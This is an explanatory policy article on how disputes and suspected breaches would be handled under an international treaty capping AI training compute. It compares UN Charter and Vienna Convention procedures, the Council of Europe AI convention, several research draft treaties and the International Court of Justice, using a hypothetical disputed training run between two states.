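# Settling disputes and handling suspected breaches under an international AI treaty

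## What treaty procedures for disputes and breaches do

An international AI treaty is a written agreement in which states accept binding duties about artificial intelligence. Most of what governments have negotiated so far concerns cooperation, human rights or weapons. A treaty limiting AI development would restrict what developers may build, most simply by capping the computing used to train a single model. Governments that joined such a treaty would eventually disagree about what a clause means or suspect each other of exceeding the cap, and they would want an answer before anyone resorted to sanctions or force. Treaties on chemical weapons, trade and the ozone layer all have procedures for that stage, which makes them the obvious models for AI. These procedures differ considerably in who decides, on what evidence and how fast.

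### Four jobs

People tend to run four jobs together under the word "enforcement".

Verification establishes the facts about how much computing a state's developers used, where, and for what. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, divides this work into checking that a state's declarations are true and checking that the state is hiding nothing relevant, such as an undeclared data centre.

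Dispute settlement is the procedure two states follow when they disagree over what a treaty means or whether one of them has complied with it. It needs facts, but it results in an interpretation of the treaty and a judgement on the states' conduct.

In a non-compliance procedure, the parties to a treaty jointly examine a state's failure to meet its obligations and try to correct it, without one state suing another. They may offer technical help and set a timetable, and the procedure can succeed without a formal finding that the state broke the treaty.

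Enforcement makes a breach costly, through lost benefits, trade restrictions, sanctions or, at the far end, force.

In practice, a body may be able to do one of these jobs but not the others. An inspector can establish a number without having the authority to decide whether it breaks the treaty, and a court can find a breach without being able to punish it. Baker and colleagues consider verification necessary for enforcement, but they advise caution with any verification device that can also enforce, for instance by requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. They also note that the first two jobs can overlap when a state that has broken the rules refuses to cooperate with the verifiers. Its treaty partners could then presume a violation, or the treaty could define refusal as a breach in itself.

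### A disputed training run

Suppose a treaty caps the training of any AI model at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. State A declares a run of 8 x 10^23 FLOP, 80 percent of the cap. State B uses its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, known in arms control as national technical means, and estimates that the run took 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP, 40 percent over the cap. B complains. A answers that the extra 6 x 10^23 FLOP went to generating synthetic data, which is training material written by an existing model, and that the treaty has no rule about synthetic data.

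Part of this dispute is about measurement. B's figure is an estimate, and if the true figure is at least 29 percent lower, A stayed within the cap on any reading of the treaty. A's answer narrows the gap, since A now admits to extra computing, but B has only A's word for what the chips were doing. Someone would have to establish that they were running the old model and not continuing to train the new one. B's evidence has a weakness too. Baker and colleagues compare six kinds of verification and mark national intelligence as more adversarial and harder for third parties to verify. Technical alternatives, such as security features inside AI chips or devices that record the traffic between chips, could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress on them. The evidence in a dispute in the next few years would therefore come largely from intelligence, whistleblowers and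 interviews with staff.

Even if A and B agreed on every number, they would still disagree about what "training" means. The total is 8 x 10^23 if the word covers only the operations that adjust the new model, and 1.4 x 10^24 if it covers all the computation a developer uses to produce it. B can argue that the cap is pointless if a developer may avoid it by moving work into data generation. A can argue that it accepted the treaty's wording and that B could have asked for different wording.

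The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general agreement on how treaties work, provides some rules for interpreting disputed terms. When the ordinary methods of reading leave a meaning ambiguous, the parties may turn to the preparatory work (the record of the negotiations). When two equally authentic language versions differ, as the English and Chinese words for "training" easily might, the parties adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Purpose is hard to apply in this field, though. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations to train does not show whether the limit addresses the danger that worried the negotiators.

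B may also not know A's intent. A's developer may have misread an unclear rule, A's ministry may not have known about the data generation when it filed the declaration, or A may have planned the breach and prepared the excuse in advance. The FLOP count is the same in each case, but B's sensible response differs. Clarifying the rule and correcting the declaration would be enough for a misunderstanding, but would reward deliberate cheating.

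### The menu in Article 33

International law obliges A and B to settle this peacefully but lets them choose how. Under Article 33 of the Charter of the United Nations, parties to a dispute that could endanger international peace and security if it continues must first seek a solution by one of the listed methods or by "other peaceful means of their own choice". *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) divides the listed methods mainly into diplomatic means, in which the disputing states look for an outcome both can accept, and arbitration and judicial settlement, in which an impartial third party makes a binding decision, normally by applying rules of law.

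| Means | What happens | Who decides | Binding? | When states consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The disputing states talk directly | The disputing states | Only if they conclude a binding agreement | In each case, unless a treaty already obliges them to consult |
| Enquiry | An impartial person or body looks into the facts | The enquirer on facts, the states on what follows | Not normally | In each case, or in advance by treaty |
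| Mediation | A third party carries messages and suggests terms | The disputing states | No | Usually in each case |
| Conciliation | A third party examines the dispute and recommends a solution | The disputing states, who may reject it | No | In each case, or in advance by treaty |
| Arbitration | Judges whom the disputing states help to choose rule on the case | The arbitrators | Yes | In each case, or in advance by treaty |
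| Judicial settlement | A standing court rules on the case | The court's judges | Yes | In each case, or in advance by treaty or declaration |
| Regional agencies or arrangements | A regional organisation applies its own procedure | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Usually through membership |

The last column matters most to a state in B's position. As Vermeer and Akande explain, no international court or tribunal can hear a case between states unless both have consented. Two states can consent after a dispute has begun, by a special agreement that refers it to a court or tribunal. They can also consent beforehand, usually through a compromissory clause, a treaty article that lets one party take another to a named court or tribunal over that treaty. A state can also accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, in general rather than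 for one treaty. It does this under the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, often with reservations. Lawyers call jurisdiction compulsory when a state has consented in advance, so that an opponent can start a case without asking again. If the AI treaty had a compromissory clause, B could file its case as soon as talks with A failed. Without one, and with no other advance consent to rely on, B would need A to agree to the case.

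Under Chapter VI of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can press the parties to settle a dispute but cannot impose a settlement. It may investigate the dispute, call on the parties to use the means listed in Article 33, and recommend a particular method, considering that states should generally take legal disputes to the ICJ. If the parties fail to settle the dispute by those means, they must refer it to the Council, which may then recommend terms. Article 33 itself sets no deadline and has no fallback for parties who cannot agree on a method.

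### When the treaty has no procedure of its own

If the treaty had no provisions on disputes, A and B would each judge for themselves whether A had broken it, and B's strongest lawful response would come from Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention*, on material breach. A material breach is either an unlawful repudiation of the whole treaty or a violation of a rule that the treaty needs to achieve its aim. The definition sets no minimum size for the violation and does not mention intent, so on a literal reading a small accidental overshoot of the central cap could qualify.

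B's options depend on how many parties the treaty has. If it binds only A and B, B can invoke a material breach by A as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. If there are more parties, all the others can act together against A, but only unanimously. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and A. Under Article 60(2)(c), any party except A can suspend the treaty with respect to itself if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party".

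That last rule may well cover a cap on AI training. Baker and colleagues note that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. This is very close to the situation the rule describes. B could therefore free itself from the cap towards every party, and so could any other party that accepted B's version of events. A dispute over 6 x 10^23 FLOP of data generation could end the whole regime without any neutral body having examined it.

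Article 65 of the *Vienna Convention* slows this down. B must notify the other parties of its claim, the measure it proposes and its reasons, and then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, B may go ahead. If A objects, as it surely would, the parties must seek a solution through the means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, and they must agree on which to use. If they find no solution within twelve months, Article 66 allows either side to go to the ICJ, but only if the dispute concerns peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart. A dispute about breach goes instead to conciliation under the convention's annex, which ends in a recommendation. Up to fifteen months could pass between B's notice and the start of conciliation.

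Other details of the convention encourage B to act hastily. A state that knows the facts and behaves as though the treaty were still operating normally can lose its right to invoke the breach, so B has a legal reason to protest early, even on weak evidence. B may also wait to give notice until another party accuses it of a violation, which arguably tempts a state to stop complying first and cite its rival's breach only when challenged. The convention does not define "special urgency", which B's lawyers would invoke immediately if they believed A was months from a dangerous model.

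Negotiators can avoid most of this, because Article 60 leaves intact whatever provisions on breach they write into the treaty itself.

### AI agreements in December 2026

No treaty now in force caps the training of AI models. Britain and Germany have a binding treaty that mentions AI, the friendship treaty they signed in Kensington in 2025. It entered into force on 8 October 2026, according to Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026). It commits them to closer cooperation on AI, defence, quantum technology and space, which gives each country little basis for accusing the other of a breach.

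The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars consider it the first binding international AI treaty. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reported that the convention was not yet in force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council, and only the European Union had deposited one. Meanwhile, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties would interpret it and monitor its implementation, but this body would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

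Other talks have stopped short of binding rules. Countries meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons agreed on 21 November to keep working towards a possible accord until 2028, without committing themselves to a binding one (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular AI dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their leaders later reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA found it in no written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The same article quotes President Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

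In the newest initiative, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification. This "Manchester Compact" remains a British proposal and does not aim to stop AI development, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Few people know what form it will take, and Burnham will probably avoid any substantive step at the Miami summit this month, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. A treaty that limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is still only a proposal, so negotiators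 are free to choose the procedures for a case like A and B's.

### Five procedures and four disagreements

The parties have five main models to choose from. B could take A to the International Court of Justice, which would be better suited to interpreting the word "training" than to assessing power readings from a data centre. It could go to arbitration, where judges chosen with the help of the disputing states make a binding decision, and some of those judges might have technical knowledge. A third model is the consultative commission, a standing, confidential body of the treaty partners that discusses compliance questions and decides only by agreement. There B might show A some of its intelligence without publishing it. Fourth, the parties could send the matter to a committee that runs a non-compliance procedure, which would begin by asking why A's declaration left out the data generation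 and how A could correct that. Fifth, they could give it to an executive council, a body of member governments that rules on compliance questions. Such a council relies on a technical secretariat, the permanent staff and inspectors who collect and assess the evidence. In some treaties a member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site on another party's territory.

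Supporters of these procedures part company on four points.

- **Outside judgement.** Some believe that states will let judges or officials rule on matters of national security if the treaty is valuable enough to them. Others think that a great power will walk away first, and that only the rivals themselves can settle such a question.
- **Mistakes or choices.** On the managerial view, most breaches come from unclear rules or lack of capacity, and help and discussion are the best response. On the enforcement view, demanding treaties hold only if a breach costs the violator more than it gains.
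- **Expert evidence.** A trusted technical body might settle whether A's run used 8 x 10^23 or 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP. Sceptics expect governments to dispute the experts' methods, or their loyalties, whenever the finding goes against them.
- **Speed.** A developer can train a model in months or less, and the model exists from then on, whatever a tribunal later decides. The question is whether any of the five procedures can reach an answer, or at least make A stop and wait, before the run is over.

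## What the AI treaty texts written so far provide

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which diplomats negotiated, leaves disputes almost entirely to the states involved. Researchers wrote the drafts that would cap AI training, and the most detailed of these sets out a dispute process that is timed in hours and can end in military strikes.

### The Council of Europe convention

If two parties disagree about what the convention means or how it applies, they must seek a settlement themselves. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of a draft, EU member states could rely on EU mechanisms, and all other parties would negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. The Conference of the Parties, where all the member governments meet, can help the two sides reach a friendly settlement but cannot impose one. These options are roughly the same as those in Article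 33 of the UN Charter, which also sets no deadline and provides no fallback.

Outside a dispute, the convention relies on governments reporting what they have done to meet its requirements. Lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird considered this a vague compliance mechanism without strict enforcement criteria, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. A legal commentary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), adds that parties must share relevant information with one another and have a body that oversees compliance. According to Freshfields' summary, each state establishes or designates its own body, so a government with doubts about another party would depend on that party's watchdog.

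Clauses this loose work better in a human rights treaty than in one that caps AI training. A government that neglects its duties on AI and human rights mostly harms people under its own jurisdiction, so the other parties lose little by continuing to comply. But a breach of a training cap gives every other party a reason to leave.

Nobody can use the clauses yet, because the convention was still four ratifications short in September 2026. According to LexBlog, a legal publishing site, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027.

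### Article XI, step by step

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race towards artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same cap as in the dispute between A and B, and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under international monitoring. They offer the text as an illustration and describe many of its numbers as guesses. They published the proposal again in July 2026, in a volume of conference proceedings.

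Under Article XI, which covers disputes, B would begin by raising its concern with A, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who runs the treaty's technical secretariat (called the Coalition Technical Body in the draft). Any party can do this without alleging a breach, because the article also covers "ambiguous situations". A then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. The draft does not specify whether the five days run from B's notice or from A's acknowledgement, so B could wait up to six and a half days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows up to ten days for this step. They halved the period because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

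If A's explanation does not satisfy B, B can ask the Council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying" the matter, and can request a challenge inspection. The Council provides whatever appropriate information it already holds. It can also have the secretariat compile documents, convene closed technical sessions and recommend ways to resolve the concern. In a closed session, B could defend its estimate of 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP before a small audience without publishing how its satellites and sensors work.

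If the Council finds that A violated the treaty, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions on A's AI activities, require A to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. Article XI gives no court a role, although it borrows from the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that encourages parties to refer suitable cases to the International Court of Justice.

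All the deadlines in this sequence apply to A, and the Council has none once B has referred the matter. Under Article X, A must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call for a challenge inspection, but the Council can take as long as it likes to make that call. Article XI also sets no consequence if A doesn't respond. Baker and colleagues suggested that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, and adding one sentence to that effect would fix this.

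The draft defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Generating synthetic data with a finished model does not adjust parameters, so the definition alone favors A. B would still have a case, because any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. A must also hand over its training code and data before it starts training. The dispute would therefore shift to whether A had described its methods honestly, which inspectors could check against documents.

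If B's reading prevailed and the run did exceed the cap, A would be in a much worse position than it might expect, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. The presumption applies to a misread rule as well as a planned breach, so A would have to overcome it even if it had made an honest mistake.

### A Council of two

Article III requires "consensus among members" for all "proactive Executive Council decisions", and a proposal fails without it. The Council's first members are the United States and China. If one of them is suspected of a breach, it takes part in the decision on its own case, and nothing in Articles III, X and XI requires it to step aside. Article 27 of the UN Charter, at least on paper, requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI.

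Article X separately requires "approval by consensus" for challenge inspections, so the accused member can block one. It can also object to individual inspectors, because both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the team.

The consensus requirement may not apply to a finding of violation, because the draft does not define "proactive" and B could argue that a ruling on a complaint is a reaction. But then the draft would have no voting rule for findings, and it is hard to imagine one that would work. In a council of two, a majority is both members, so the accused could block a finding just as it can under consensus. If the accused had to step aside, its rival would decide alone, and the ruling would not be impartial.

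The veto also applies outside Article XI. The technical secretariat can order a pause in a training run when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, which is the draft's closest equivalent to an emergency injunction. Each Council member can veto the secretariat's decisions, so the United States or China could apparently cancel a pause on its own developer's run.

States outside the Council have no such protection. If the United States and China agreed, they could order an inspection in India or France, or require either country to give up chips, without that country having a vote. A Council member would probably veto such measures against a close ally. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that the treaty will be more responsive if few states have to agree on changes. They expect the Council to grow, but under the consensus rule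 each new member would also have a veto.

### Verification and force without the Council

Under Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, so that neither has to depend on the Council for assurance about the other. The secretariat must also give both governments, unfiltered, everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Both would then have the same information from the secretariat, even if they never agreed on whether a breach had occurred.

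For declared runs, the draft also gives the rivals a stronger check than a complaint procedure. Before anyone trains a model above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both countries must be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. A's declared run of 8 x 10^23 FLOP would have needed B's signature before it began, and B could have asked about synthetic data then. A veto helps a suspected cheat only when the run is undeclared, because B must then rely on its own intelligence, on whistleblowers (whom the draft protects and offers asylum) or on an inspection that A can block.

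In that situation, B can still act under Article XII. A party with "credible evidence" that another state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, may take Protective Actions without asking the Council. These include cyber operations, the seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and may not be a pretext for conquest or regime change. The acting state must publish a statement explaining the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation.

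Several of these safeguards are weaker than they look. Under B, states are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a secret training run is nearly always time-sensitive. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish one that was unnecessary or disproportionate, but the same consensus rule seems to apply if the United States or China carried it out. An action ends when the coalition certifies that the danger is over, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or when the acting state decides for itself that the threat has passed. The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack.

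Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue for writing force into the text because an explicit threat deters better than an implied one and written conditions make abuse harder. Both points are reasonable, but their historical examples are less reassuring. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be far more dangerous, and both governments know it. The threat is therefore least believable in the dispute where the Council is most likely to deadlock.

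The draft gives the two leading powers much better evidence but leaves each to judge for itself whether the other has breached the treaty, as general treaty law already does.

### Outvoting a great power

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister draft that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same complaint steps and the same 36-hour and five-day limits, but no veto. Its Executive Council has 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats by right, and the parties elect the other ten. A majority approves challenge inspections and decides on violations. With every member present, a majority is eight votes, so neither the United States nor China could block a finding alone, and all five permanent members together could not block one either.

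A state that lost such a vote could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or disable them under supervision, and it would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. It is unclear whether the United States or China would sign on those terms, and the drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

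The version with the majority rule also gives the rivals less information. Its agency keeps details of declared runs to itself unless it determines that a run violates the treaty, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. This version has no separate American and Chinese verification efforts, so it relies on the agency and a vote, whereas the other text relies on the two powers to watch each other. A negotiator could combine the majority vote with the other text's unfiltered data, but a great power would then give up both its veto and its secrets.

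### Drafts that leave disputes to the parties

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed a ban above the same 10^24 FLOP but included almost no procedure for handling a complaint before it reaches the Security Council. Article XII, which cites Article 33 of the UN Charter, requires states in a dispute to "consult together" and settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. One state could propose arbitration and the other could decline. Separately, every party undertakes to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto binding measures.

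Other provisions of Miotti's draft might calm a dispute without resolving it. The parties would set up a hotline between leaders and meet at least once a year in Geneva. Each would also test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. Those plans could work very quickly, but only A's government could activate A's plan. The draft does not create a body that could rule on B's complaint. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, and to negotiate a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate inside their borders.

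Another 2023 proposal, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would create a commission, allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and ban anyone from training models above 2.5 x 10^25. By A's own count, its run would have been eight times the lower limit, so the dispute about synthetic data would not have mattered. Close cases would still arise around 10^23. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this and other proposals, concentrating on thresholds and institutions.

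Scholefield and colleagues also recommended a conditional treaty of their own, under which development above a compute threshold may continue if audits find the risk acceptable. Government AI safety institutes would evaluate the models, and if they judged a risk unacceptable, the states parties should make sure that development pauses. The recommendations include no procedure for disputes between states. They leave enforcement to each state, though the paper suggests that inspections by an international institution might help reduce suspicion and the potential for conflict.

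That omission would be serious in practice. The review notes that security clearances may prevent an institute from running the most sensitive tests on models developed outside its own jurisdiction, so institutes would have to recognise each other's results. If A's institute tested A's model and passed it, and B's institute disagreed, nobody would have the authority to decide between them. The authors want both the United States and China in the treaty, but by their account China had no official national institute, only five bodies that together did similar work.

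### The clauses compared

| Text | Who may complain | Who decides | By what vote | Within what time | Role for a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Any party in a dispute with another | The disputing parties, with help from the Conference of the Parties | Agreement between them | No deadline | Only if both sides choose one; EU members may use EU mechanisms |
| Scher and colleagues | Any party | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Consensus | 36 hours to acknowledge and 5 days to clarify; no limit for the Council | None |
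| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Any party | Executive Council of 15 | Majority | 36 hours to acknowledge and 5 days to clarify; no limit for the Council | None |
| Miotti | Any party in a dispute with another | The disputing parties | Agreement between them | No deadline | Only if both sides choose one |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No complaint procedure | Safety institutes assess models; states enforce | Not specified | Not specified | None |

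## The case for the International Court of Justice

B could avoid the deadlock of a two-member council by suing A at the International Court of Justice, which has 15 judges. Every UN member is a party to the Court's Statute, but B can sue only if A has consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

### How cases reach the Court

States seldom refer a dispute to the Court jointly, by special agreement. Vermeer and Akande count 18 such referrals among the 150 contentious cases (lawsuits between states) filed up to December 2019. In ten more, the applicant filed without the respondent's prior consent and invited it to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

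In 111 cases, one state sued another on the basis of consent given in advance. The applicant invoked the optional clause in 53 of these, a compromissory clause in 59, and a general treaty on settling disputes in 30. These figures total more than 111 because applicants often relied on several grounds.

Treaties have become the main route to the Court. In *Once burned, twice shy*, Fontanelli (2021) found that, of 42 unilateral cases brought since 2000, 34 rested on a treaty clause and 16 on the optional clause, with eight using both. The 34 include cases under general settlement treaties as well as compromissory clauses, and 13 of them came under one general settlement treaty, the Pact of Bogotá between American states. Without those 13, treaty clauses still lead by 21 to 16.

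The Court has become busier since then. Its president told the General Assembly in October 2026 that a record 24 contentious cases were pending, according to the Syrian news agency SANA. In one of the latest, the Democratic Republic of the Congo accuses Rwanda of violating four human rights treaties, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *UN Updates 2026 issue 2* (2026).

The Court would probably need a clause in the AI treaty itself to hear disputes under it. By 2014, about 70 states had made optional clause declarations, which accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Britain has one, which its legal adviser cited as proof of British support for the Court (Langrish, in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*), but neither the United States nor China does. States now rarely include compromissory clauses, which refer disputes under a treaty to the Court, in new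 treaties.

A clause giving the Court jurisdiction would be easy to draft. The Swiss FDFA's *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which Switzerland wrote with six other governments, offers a one-sentence model. It lets either side refer to the Court any dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application" that negotiation has failed to settle. The model can also be limited to a single article, so negotiators who feared lawsuits over inspections and intelligence could let the Court hear only disputes about the article that defines training.

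### From application to judgment

B would start with a written application that names A, describes the dispute and identifies the clause. It could ask for provisional measures at the same time. These are interim orders to protect the rights in dispute until the Court rules, and the Court has treated them as binding since its *LaGrand* judgment of 2001. To obtain them, B would have to show that the clause appears to give the Court jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible and connected to the measures it wants, and that irreparable harm could occur before the final judgment. It would not have to prove a breach at this stage.

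The Court can issue such orders within weeks. South Africa sued Israel over Gaza on 29 December 2023 and obtained a first order on 26 January 2024. A second order that March required Israel to report within one month on what it had done to comply, according to the United Nations' account of the Court's work. In 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence of the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. B could ask the Court to order A to stop the run, keep its computing logs and report back. But A might ignore the order. The Court told Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine in March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine sued, but Russian attacks continue, according to Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026).

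A could next raise preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Court should not hear the case. It might claim that B never seriously negotiated, or that the dispute is really about national security rather than the treaty. A has three months to object after B delivers its memorial, the first full written argument. If A objects, work on the merits stops until the Court has ruled on the objections. Under Article 36(6) of the Court's Statute, the judges settle any dispute about their own jurisdiction (Tomuschat, 2019, *Article 36*). They need not wait for an objection if they obviously lack jurisdiction. Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates under the Genocide Convention in March 2025, and the Court struck out the case two months later because the Emirates had excluded the Court's jurisdiction when joining the convention.

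If the case goes ahead, each side submits written arguments and then appears at a hearing. In the Gaza case, the Court gave South Africa almost seven months to submit its arguments and Israel another nine to respond, and later extended Israel's deadline. The judgment is final and cannot be appealed.

Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges members to comply with the Court's decisions in their own cases. If A defied a judgment, B could go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" recommend or decide on measures. The Council has no duty to act, and a permanent member can veto a resolution directed at itself, as the United States did in October 1986 after losing to Nicaragua. The Charter's requirement that parties to a dispute abstain would not prevent such a veto, because it applies to votes under Chapter VI and Article 94 is in Chapter XIV. Lawyers also disagree about whether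 B could ask the Council to enforce provisional measures, because Article 94(2), which lets a state turn to the Council, mentions only judgments. If A were the United States or China, a ruling would therefore damage its reputation and legal standing but would not expose it to measures ordered by the Council.

### What supporters see in the Court

Supporters first argue that the court is neutral, because neither A nor B can choose the bench. Judges need an absolute majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, according to Anadolu's *UN elects 5 judges to International Court of Justice for 9-year terms* (2026), and the veto does not apply to that vote. One of the judges elected this November, Dapo Akande, co-wrote the count of cases cited above. If only one side has a national among the judges, the other can appoint a judge for the case, so the two appear on equal terms.

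The Court would also let smaller powers such as India or France sue on their own initiative, without a council seat or a great power's permission. The draft treaties with an American and Chinese council do not offer this. Small and middle powers wanted the Court to have compulsory jurisdiction over every member from the start, and the optional clause was the compromise that the great powers would accept.

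Once A has accepted a clause giving the Court jurisdiction, it cannot stop the case by refusing to cooperate. If A stays away from the hearings, the judges can still rule, as long as they are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that B's claim is well founded in fact and law. A's earlier consent also makes the ruling harder to reject. Fontanelli quotes the lawyer Christian Tomuschat's view that compliance would be "abysmal" if states had no choice about the Court's jurisdiction.

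For a treaty with many parties, the Court's best feature may be that it would interpret the text consistently. A judgment formally binds only A and B, and only in that case. But the judges give full reasons and seldom depart from them later, so a developer in a third country could rely on them when planning. Under Article 63 of the Statute, any other party to the treaty may also intervene on how to interpret it, and is then bound by the interpretation in the judgment. Colombia and Libya used this article in the Gaza case. If thirty governments intervened on the meaning of "training", one judgment would bind them all to the same interpretation.

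A lawsuit can also help the parties reach a deal. Ecuador sued Colombia over herbicide that Colombian aircraft sprayed near the border, and the two settled before judgment. According to the Swiss FDFA handbook, both countries said an agreement would have been difficult, if not impossible, without the Court.

These arguments are strongest when the parties disagree about what the treaty's words mean, and are less useful for judging how the Court would handle a dispute over what happened inside a data centre.

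### How the judges handle technical evidence

The Court has no laboratory or inspectors. It can appoint its own experts under Article 50 of the Statute, and it did so in its first case, over British warships that struck mines in the Corfu Channel off Albania. The experts were naval officers, who went to the coast to test whether anyone could have laid the mines without Albanian lookouts noticing, and the judges gave their report great weight. Since then the Court has appointed experts only a few times, and it usually relies on the parties' evidence.

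*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) exposed the weakness of the Court's habit of judging technical evidence without independent experts. Argentina claimed that a large Uruguayan mill was polluting the river that forms their border. Each side submitted thousands of pages of data on phosphorus, dioxins and algae, and presented its scientists as members of its legal team, so nobody could cross-examine them as witnesses. The judges criticised this practice but weighed the data themselves, without appointing experts. They found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify the two countries' joint river commission before authorising the mills. They also held that Argentina had to prove its pollution claim and had failed to do so. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, arguing that a court without scientific training should have sought independent help with such evidence.

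The Court did better in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), partly because it asked an easier question. Japan had been killing whales under a treaty exception for "purposes of scientific research", and Australia said the research was a pretext. This time two experts for Australia and one for Japan submitted written statements and answered questions from both sides and the judges. Japan's expert, Lars Walløe, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes.

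The judges asked whether the design of Japan's whaling programme was reasonable for its stated aims, and they expected Japan to explain it. They did not try to decide whether the science was good. Japan had planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but over seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, without changing its aims. By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits were not for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

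In both cases the judges were more comfortable assessing procedure and reasons than measurements. Each case took nearly four years, and the mill in the first had been running for more than two years when the court ruled.

### Advisory opinions

The General Assembly, the Security Council and other authorised UN bodies can ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question without anyone suing a state. The opinion is not binding. A state cannot request an opinion on its own, and neither could an AI treaty's council unless the General Assembly had authorised it as a UN agency.

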